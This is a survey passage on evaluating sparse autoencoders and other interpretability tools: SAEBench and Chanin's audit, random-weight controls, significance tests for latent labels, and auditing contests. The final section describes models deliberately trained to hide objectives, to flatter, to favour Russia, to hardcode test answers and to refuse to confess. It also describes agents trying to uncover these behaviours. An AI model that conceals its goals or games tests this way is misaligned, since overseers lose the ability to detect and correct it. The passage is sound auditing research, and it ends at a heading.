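Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used the model's own activations, but no SAE. They ran a model before and after finetuning on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

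δ = average of (activation after finetuning − activation before finetuning)

δ was often related to the finetuning even though the texts were not. The researchers translated δ into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word. They also used it to steer the finetuned model. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about "cozy cat coffee".

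To avoid relying on their own interpretation, they gave such clues to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to identify what each of 33 models had been finetuned for. Another language model, which had the correct answer, graded each response from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant the agent had roughly the right subject.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
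|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them (best result) | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent started without a description of the finetuning, so this was discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense, and a subtraction was enough. Their distinction explains why a probe cannot do this, but it doesn't imply that an SAE is necessary. The test compared the subtraction only with prompting, so it doesn't show whether an SAE would have found more.

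The models were also unusually easy to interpret. Each model's finetuning examples tended to share one subject, and the model seems to have learned to represent that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues undid the change along δ, predictions got worse on the finetuning data but, for two of the three models they tested, improved on ordinary text, a sign of overfitting. The broad finetuning that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow finetuning data also weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2. For one model, even a tenth as much unrelated text removed the traces, although that model also learned less of what it was meant to learn.

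## SAEBench and the audit of its measures, 2025–2026

Most of the tests so far compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with other methods, but people trying to build better SAEs also need to compare them with one another. Until 2025, researchers mostly ranked SAEs by how well they reconstructed a model's activations at a given sparsity. In March 2025, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and 13 others published *SAEBench*, a set of eight measures, most of them closer to what people might want an SAE to do. Four are familiar: loss recovered, an automated interpretability score, a version of RAVEL, and Farrell and colleagues' unlearning test. The other four are sparse probing, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and a measure of absorption.

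The SAEBench team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. It trained every SAE on the same text in the same order, so that differences in score would come from their designs. Simple baselines beat SAEs on several tasks, but the team kept those tasks so that the benchmark would cover a wide range of criteria.

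### How the four measures work

Sparse probing tests whether a concept has a latent of its own. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as deciding whether a text is in French. The program averages each latent's activation over the text, picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a logistic regression on those alone. The score is the regression's accuracy on new texts. Here k is 1, 2 or 5, and the main results use 1, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had given their SAE probes 16 or 128 latents.

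Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting a few latents can take one concept out of a classifier and leave another intact. One version uses short biographies of professors and nurses:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell the professions apart, using only male professors and female nurses. It can succeed by detecting profession or gender, and it learns some of both.
2. Test it on a balanced set that also has female professors and male nurses. Its accuracy drops, because it has partly learned gender.
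3. Train a separate probe for gender, and find the n latents that contribute most to it.
4. Set those latents to zero and test the first classifier again.

A latent's contribution in step 3 is

(d·p) × (average activation for one gender − average activation for the other)

where d is the latent's direction and p is the gender probe's. A latent that fires equally for men and women contributes nothing. The final score is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

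SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If the biased classifier gets 65% on the balanced set, an unbiased one gets 95%, and ablation raises the biased one to 80%, SCR is 0.5. An SAE that mixes gender and profession in the same latents will score lower, because ablating those latents also removes information about profession.

SCR needs texts with two labels. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only one label with several classes, for example accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. The program trains a probe for each profession, sets the latents that contribute most to one probe to zero, and checks all the probes again:

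TPP = average fall in the targeted probe's accuracy − average fall in the other probes' accuracy

If deleting the accountant latents costs the accountant probe 12 percentage points and the others 2 on average, the result is 0.10.

SCR and TPP come from an earlier paper by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They are meant to be harder to pass than a steering test. Increasing one latent's activation can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many latents, but zeroing latents removes a concept only if it covers nearly all the latents that carry it. Karvonen and colleagues called the best number of latents to zero an open question. *SAEBench* reports results for up to 500 latents but concentrates on 20, about as many as a person could inspect.

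The absorption measure extends the spelling test of Chanin and colleagues to cases where the main latent still fires weakly or several others share its work, and to every layer of the model. For each word whose first letter a linear probe gets right, it adds up how much of the probe's direction comes from the main latents for that letter and how much comes from others:

absorption = amount from other latents / (amount from main latents + amount from other latents)

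If, for the word "short", the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 unit along the direction and other latents contribute 4, absorption is 0.8. Absorption counts as zero when the main latents account for the whole direction.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The main finding was that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve scores on the other measures. For instance, gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than SAEs trained by p-annealing, the method from the study of chess and Othello models, but had more absorption. SAEs with larger dictionaries recovered more of the loss and had higher automated interpretability scores, but most types scored worse on absorption and SCR as they grew.

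Matryoshka SAEs were the clearest case. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named them after Russian nesting dolls, because one dictionary contains several smaller ones and each has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents. With five sizes, the reconstruction part of the loss is

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + ‖x − x̂₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

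where x̂₁ uses only the first 2,048 latents, x̂₂ the first 6,144, and x̂₅ all 65,536.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the first 2,048 latents include the general "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent that would absorb it. The smallest dictionary then has to use the general latent to reconstruct "short", and the reconstruction is poor if that latent stays off.

Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAEs with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number on each token. With an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

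| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

On *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs generally did best on five of the eight measures when L0 was between 40 and 200, although BatchTopK SAEs had the best reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAEs' lead grew with dictionary size, but they often lost it at higher L0. They also took about 50% longer to train. Their advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia 160M, which the team attributed to such a small model representing professions and gender less well. Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both Matryoshka SAEs and the benchmark on which they did well, so an outside check on the measures was desirable.

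### Five properties and three tests

David Chanin, who had helped write the absorption measure, examined the rest of the set in May 2026. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, lists five properties that a good measure of SAE quality should have:

- Its scores follow true quality wherever true quality can be calculated.
- Its scores rise as an SAE trains.
- The same SAE gets nearly the same score every time.
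- Differences between SAEs are much larger than the measure's own fluctuations.
- SAEs keep the same ranking when the experimenter changes a setting that shouldn't matter, such as the number of latents to delete.

No single collection of SAEs could test all five, so Chanin scored one SAE repeatedly, others at intervals during training, and a third group trained on artificial data with known features. The audit covered sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, the automated interpretability score and a later variant of sparse probing with 113 datasets. It left out absorption, which tests for one fault rather than measuring general quality.

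### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin did the repeat runs on a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The last column gives the smallest difference in score between two SAEs, each scored once, that would support concluding with 95% confidence that one was better.

| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest meaningful difference |
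|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

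The last column is 2.78 × √2 × the standard deviation. The √2 accounts for variation in both scores, and 2.78 is the usual multiplier when the standard deviation comes from only five runs.

TPP with 50 latents averaged 0.094, and two SAEs' scores must differ by 0.083 to give good evidence that one is better. A second SAE could score 0.17, nearly twice as much, and still fall short of that threshold. Averaging several runs reduces the difference needed. The threshold is also specific to this SAE. The standard deviation was 0.006 on an SAE for GPT-2 small and 0.003 on one for Llama 3.1 8B, which would lower the necessary difference to about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively.

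### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at up to 28 points during training. Reconstruction error, sparse probing and the automated interpretability score all improved. TPP improved for all four SAEs with 10 or fewer latents deleted, but got worse for all four with 50 or more deleted. SCR got worse for both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting. With 10 latents deleted, the SCR score of one BatchTopK SAE fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the period Chanin analysed.

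The scores may well rise quickly early in training and then fall slowly, which would reconcile this result with Karvonen and colleagues' 2024 finding that both scores rose with training. Their SAEs trained on only about 200 million tokens and made most of their gains in the first 20 million, while Chanin's trends leave out the first 100 million.

A drop in SCR with longer training could mean that the measure is faulty or that the SAE has become worse at separating concepts. The second explanation is conceivable because absorption lowers the training loss. Deciding between the two explanations requires SAEs whose quality is known.

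### Activations with 16,384 known features

*SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, generates artificial activations for this purpose. It has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space, so the directions overlap. To make an activation, a program chooses which features are present, multiplies each one's direction by a random strength and adds the results. Each activation contains about 34 features. Some features are common, but most are rare. Two thirds of all the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature like "dog" can be present only if "animal" is, and "dog" and "bird" are never present together.

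The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than a language model has features. True quality is the average cosine similarity between the directions of paired latents and features, after a program has paired them as well as it can.

Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best even though they reconstructed poorly, which supports the main finding of *SAEBench* without relying on any of its measures. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting what each one explains before choosing the next. This gave them the best reconstruction but a poor match to the features. When the researchers made the feature directions overlap more, the SAEs' reconstruction improved but the match got worse, because they were exploiting accidental overlaps between features.

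For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five types and seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of three measures. A sparse probing task might be to tell whether feature 1,347 is present. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the 35 SAEs matched their order by true quality, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The settings in the table are 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 deleted latents for the other two measures.

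| Measure | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked true quality fairly well, but with 16 latents nearly every SAE scored over 99% on single common features, so the scores barely separate the better SAEs. TPP with 10 latents had no relationship to true quality. Its ranking matched the true ranking better on features the SAEs were too small to learn, where a sound measure should have detected nothing.

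With 10 latents deleted, SCR had fairly good agreement, at 0.65. But when Chanin scored a perfect dictionary, made of the 4,096 most common true features with exactly the right activations, SCR placed it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Agreement ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the artificial data, though each variant had only five trained SAEs. With 500 latents deleted, the better SAEs tended to score worse, possibly because a good SAE needs few latents for the unwanted concept, so deleting 500 mostly does unrelated damage. *SAEBench* had already warned that its patterns broke down at 500.

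Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. Dropping the two measures somewhat weakens the benchmark's case for Matryoshka SAEs, but the absorption results and the artificial data still favour these SAEs. Other claims depend more heavily on SCR and TPP. *Aligned Training* (2026), published in the same month as the audit, uses SCR to test whether a new training method makes latents more useful for downstream work. In November, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still reported SCR and TPP alongside sparse probing, with between 2 and 100 latents deleted.

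These results depend on how closely the artificial data resembles a language model. Its features are straight directions by construction, while some concepts in real models may not be. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, how often they occur together or how strongly they overlap, so the researchers had to choose these numbers. Their choices affected the results. When features occurred more often or varied more in strength, sparse probing also began to reflect SAE quality on features the SAE had not learned. A type of SAE that fails on such convenient data is unlikely to work on a real model, but a measure that works on this data could still be misleading on a real model. Chanin also could not test RAVEL or the automated interpretability score this way, because artificial features have no names and do not come from text.

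### Sparse probing with 113 datasets

The best-performing measure was the variant of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues to compare SAEs with each other instead of with ordinary probes.

Chanin credits two choices in the variant's design. It averages over 113 datasets instead of 5, so the peculiarities of any one dataset matter less. It also tries several strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the classifier's weights small, and selects one on held-out data, whereas the other measures fix such settings in advance. In the artificial version of SCR, for example, raising one such setting, the number of examples per training step, from 16 to 64 lowered the measure's agreement with true quality from 0.79 to 0.54. In the training experiment, the 113-dataset variant showed differences between the four SAEs that were five to seven times as large as the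 fluctuations between checkpoints, compared with roughly three to four times for ordinary sparse probing, 1.8 times for automated interpretability and 14 times for reconstruction error.

The variant uses only the latents' firing pattern and ignores the directions they write, so it cannot detect faults in those directions. When Chanin shuffled the directions among the latents of a real SAE, which ruins it for steering or ablation, the score stayed at 0.881. Ordinary sparse probing and automated interpretability also failed to detect the damage. Scores on SCR, TPP and RAVEL all fell sharply, so a researcher who drops SCR and TPP still needs RAVEL, or at least reconstruction error, to catch such a fault.

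The four SAEs in the training experiment also differed greatly from one another, whereas researchers more often compare small changes to one design. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries the training loss used at each step, and repeated each from three random seeds. With one latent, design accounted for 27% of the variation in scores on the 113-dataset variant, and the random seed and changes between checkpoints accounted for the rest. With 16 latents, a different design scored highest for each of the three seeds. Only seven of the 34 scores Chanin checked could distinguish the designs with any confidence, and four of those were basic statistics such as reconstruction error.

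The measures also ranked the four similar SAEs less consistently than the four very different ones. The average correlation between two measures' rankings fell from 0.44 to 0.08, so which of the similar SAEs looked best depended mainly on the measure a researcher chose.

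## Scores that random networks and random features also earn, 2025–2026

Ranking sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against one another cannot show that any of them has found something the model learned, because they may all score well for another reason. To test for this with a random control, researchers remove whatever the method is supposed to find, repeat the analysis and compare the scores. If the score hardly falls, a high score is not evidence that the method found it. Adebayo and colleagues used this reasoning when they randomised the networks that saliency maps were meant to explain.

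Controls can show different things depending on what the researcher randomises. Randomising the language model's weights removes everything the model learned but leaves the text it reads unchanged. Randomising part of the SAE removes some of what the SAE learned about the model, while the model itself stays intact.

### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

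- Trained: the ordinary model.
- Fully randomised: random numbers replace every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original.
- Randomised except for embeddings: the same, but the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input.
- Step 0: the model as it was before training began.
- Noise control: the trained model, but with a new random vector for each token every time it occurs, so that "cat" never has the same vector twice.

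Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 latents from each SAE and then, in the fuzzing test, judged whether the marked tokens were the ones on which a latent fires. The randomised models scored close to the trained ones, and only the noise control scored clearly worse. Reconstruction scores followed broadly the same pattern, which did not change when the researchers trained the SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text.

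Heap and colleagues also found that an SAE with clearly worse reconstruction than their usual SAEs got similar interpretability scores. They trained it on Pythia 1B with only twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and only four latents active per token.

### How text alone produces readable latents

A random network still treats a given token consistently. Suppose an activation is x = D·z, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of what is present in the text, with few entries above zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

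W·x = (W·D)·z

An SAE may be able to recover the same sparse list, because the directions have changed but z has not. It cannot do this in the noise control, because no direction represents the same token twice.

Because real networks also have nonlinear steps, Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and noise through a small random network. SAEs could reconstruct the sparse inputs with much sparser activity than the noise inputs. The gap was much smaller for the network's outputs, so random networks may create sparse structure as well as preserve it. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

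Many latents from randomised models were simple. One fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", though the language model described it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A latent from the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

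entropy = −(p₁·log p₁ + p₂·log p₂ + …)

where p is a token's share of the latent's total activation in its top examples. A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0. With logarithms to base 2, one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but not in randomised ones. In Pythia 6.9B, only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still got high interpretability scores. The average score concealed this difference.

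Commenters in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, also argued that single-token latents raise the average score for random networks because they are the easiest to describe. One commenter noted that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had run a random-weights control on their one-layer model in 2023. They too found single-token latents but could not make much sense of the others.

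The first version of Heap and colleagues' paper suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The evidence better supports the revised version's narrower claim that a high average interpretability score does not prove that an SAE has found learned computations.

### Artificial data with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features present at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data's feature count and sparsity. In one dataset, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 6% of examples down to about 0.0003%, to imitate the long tail of rare features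 in language models.

| Type of SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance on the long-tailed data. They mostly found common features, which matter most for reconstruction because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for about 99%.

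The result for equal frequencies is harder to dismiss. Three types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the right directions, so a dictionary can be nearly all wrong and still get a respectable reconstruction score. The right directions could be found, since TopK succeeded. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's fixed number of active latents per example left less room for alternative solutions.

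The failures may depend partly on how the researchers trained the SAEs. When they tested the same four types on SynthSAEBench, TopK again did best and Matryoshka did worst. The benchmark's creators had found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, but they used their own training settings and a slightly different measure.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They built three controls by restricting either the encoder, which determines when latents fire, or the decoder, which holds their directions, and training the rest:

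- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use them.
- Frozen encoder: each latent responds to a fixed random direction in the activations. Training sets only its threshold and the direction it writes.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point. After each training step, the program pulls back any that have gone too far.

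The paper's summary compares fully trained SAEs with these controls and finds 0.90 against 0.87 for interpretability, 0.72 against 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.72 against 0.73 for causal editing, which is the RAVEL test of changing one fact about a city. But those figures use whichever control did best on each measure. The table gives the separate results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three random seeds:

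| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No control came close to the trained SAEs on every measure. The frozen decoder did well at probing but poorly at causal editing, where an intervention that changed nothing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at causal editing but not at probing. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and causal editing. With only three seeds, the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence that the controls and trained SAEs performed equally well.

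The researchers also learned little from causal editing outside layer 12. Even fully trained SAEs did poorly in layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, scoring only 0.51 to 0.53, so it means little that the controls scored about the same.

The probing results are more troubling for SAEs. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept, even if random directions determine when they fire. A single latent from the frozen encoder scored 0.638 this way, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues used the five-latent test to check whether SAEs might represent concepts with groups of latents rather than single ones. The trained SAEs beat the best control on that test too, by 3% to 8%.

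### Why the soft-frozen decoder is not very random

The soft-frozen decoder produced the most striking results, but it is also the most contestable control. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If r is its random starting direction, training can turn it into

v = 0.8·r + 0.6·u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. In a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's activations (2,304), a real feature will be almost at right angles to r, so u can point almost exactly at the feature. The latent then has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. A soft-frozen latent can therefore contain a good deal of learned information.

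Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of any latent reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but not a useful partial one. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. The losses are small, but a limit of 0.95 still permits a cosine similarity of about 0.31 with a real feature.

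They chose this design because, in an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions were still close to where they started, and was 0.86 at the end. They suggest that SAEs may get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to a random dictionary, but do not claim to have confirmed this.

Another problem with both decoder controls is that the encoder, which determines when latents fire, was free to learn. Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire, as Chanin's shuffling test showed, so the frozen encoder is a better test of these two scores. It did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88.

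The controls are still useful as a minimum standard. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on SAEs, and recommend training all three controls alongside any new type of SAE. Other researchers now use similar checks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several measures on an image model. One gave trained SAEs and an untrained one nearly the same score, and another scored the untrained SAE higher, but measures that matched latents to human annotations were much lower for the untrained SAE. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the outcomes of clinical trials, names for SAE latents passed verification significantly more often than names for random directions, but a classifier using the SAE was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate, with an uncertainty range from −1.2 to 4.9.

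### Treating an explanation as an estimate

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had deliberately tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research needs the statistical practices that neuroscience developed after such false positives.

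On this view, an explanation is an estimate made from limited data, like an average from a survey. Researchers should state what it is meant to explain, report how much it varies with the data, random seed and settings, and compare it with a specific alternative. One such alternative is that a random network of the same design would give an equally good result. With B random networks, the test is

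p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks scores as high, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper applies this test to linear probes, with 100 random networks each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing in every layer of the language model BERT, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The comparison measures what the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain the information, much of which is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. A probe for the locations of places explained about 45% of the variation from Pythia 160M's embeddings alone, and about 38% after random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

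Beating a random network is weak evidence for an explanation, because several incompatible explanations may all do so, as when a model has two redundant routes to an answer. In the paper's small example of such a model, setting each component's value directly rules out the circuits that contain only one route. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, from these requirements.

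### A test for one latent's label

Suppose a language model has labelled a latent "apologies". A researcher collects eight new texts, and someone who cannot see the activations marks four as apologies. The latent's highest activations are:

| Texts | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 9, 7, 6, 2 | 6 |
| Other texts | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The difference is 5. If the label had nothing to do with the latent, any four of the eight texts would be equally likely to be the apologies. Of the 70 ways to choose those four, only the real one and the one that swaps the 2 for the 3 give a difference of 5 or more. So p is 2/70, or about 0.03.

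This calculation is valid only if the researcher chose the latent before looking at these texts. Someone who searched 10,000 unrelated latents could expect up to about 286 to do as well by luck. To account for the search, the researcher can shuffle the marks, find the largest difference among all the latents, and repeat. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) did this 200 times with two groups of texts. The largest difference averaged 1.43 after shuffling, and no shuffle came close to the 31.55 for the real groups. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses the same problem with "knockoffs", artificial variables that resemble the latents but have no connection of their own to the outcome. They help limit the share of false discoveries.

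Shuffling the marks doesn't change the network, so a latent from a random transformer that fired on the word "sorry" could also pass. The researcher would have to repeat the search on SAEs trained on randomised networks to find out whether training the network made a difference. They would also need apologies that don't contain "sorry", and texts that use the word without apologising, such as "a sorry state of affairs", to tell whether the latent responds to apologies or just to the word.

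## Auditing contests: can a tool help find what was planted in a model? 2025–2026

Even a latent whose label passes every statistical check may be of no use to someone investigating a model. Auditing contests measure that use directly. Researchers train a model to have a hidden property, hand it to investigators who don't know what the property is, and count how often they find it:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

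Researchers call a model trained this way a model organism. They know what they trained it to do, which gives them ground truth for marking an investigator's report right or wrong, even though they don't know how the model represents the property or computes its answers. They know less than the makers of semi-synthetic circuits, who planted the computation itself, but more than most users of SAEs for discovery, who worked on models where nobody knew what there was to find.

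### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of people who investigated the model found the objective. The teams had several techniques, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success to inspecting which SAE latents fired.

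That makes it one of the better-known successes for SAEs, but a contest with one model, four teams and several techniques can't show how much the SAEs contributed. The teams couldn't try again without SAEs either, because they already knew the secret. Other researchers therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which start each run with no memory of earlier ones. An experimenter can then repeat the contest hundreds of times and change one tool at a time.

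### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, presented as a fictional model called PRISM-4. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked. A model that was concealing a behaviour might not, so the team also trained them not to confess. It used either ordinary finetuning on conversations with the admissions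 edited out, or a method called KTO, which also penalises the original admissions and worked better. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one further tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if a language-model judge decided that any of them described the planted behaviour. Ten guesses is a generous allowance, but it was the same in every condition. Each condition had 896 runs, 16 per model.

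| What the agent had besides chat | Success, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A black-box technique for drawing out hidden information (three kinds) | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same techniques, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models that answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the end and lists the words it would produce. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then given ordinary finetuning against confessing, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and given the same finetuning, they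 changed success by less than a percentage point. On the KTO models they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations.

The best black-box tool, which has the model continue pieces of text, was also unreliable on some models. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The difference may arise because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour is good at continuing such documents. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

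### Evidence that the agent did not use

One planted behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI, which models expressed only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The SAE showed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

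The SAE clearly helped here, but activation oracles also led to success in 14 runs, and two of the tools with a helper model did so in 15. The team had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune its tools, for instance to decide how strictly to filter the latents. Across the whole benchmark, SAEs helped little in any of the four groups.

On another model, good evidence led nowhere. When this model can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that returns the answers expected by the tests and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the mark, but the agents went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap: a tool can give informative outputs without raising the agent's success. They found several causes:

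- Agents left tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-continuation tool, the agent never called it.
- Tools distracted agents. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents went after those.
- Agents had the right clue but didn't think of the right hypothesis. Summaries from Petri plainly described a model growing more and more enthusiastic, and agents took it for sycophancy.

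A contest therefore measures the tool and the investigator together, and a low score may be due to either. To score the tools separately, the team told a stronger language model what the planted behaviour was and had it judge whether each output pointed towards it. But clues are much easier to recognise once you know the answer, so this overstates what a real investigator would get from the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest agent available in 2026, and the team thought better agents might narrow the gap.

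### Pando and the elicitation confounder

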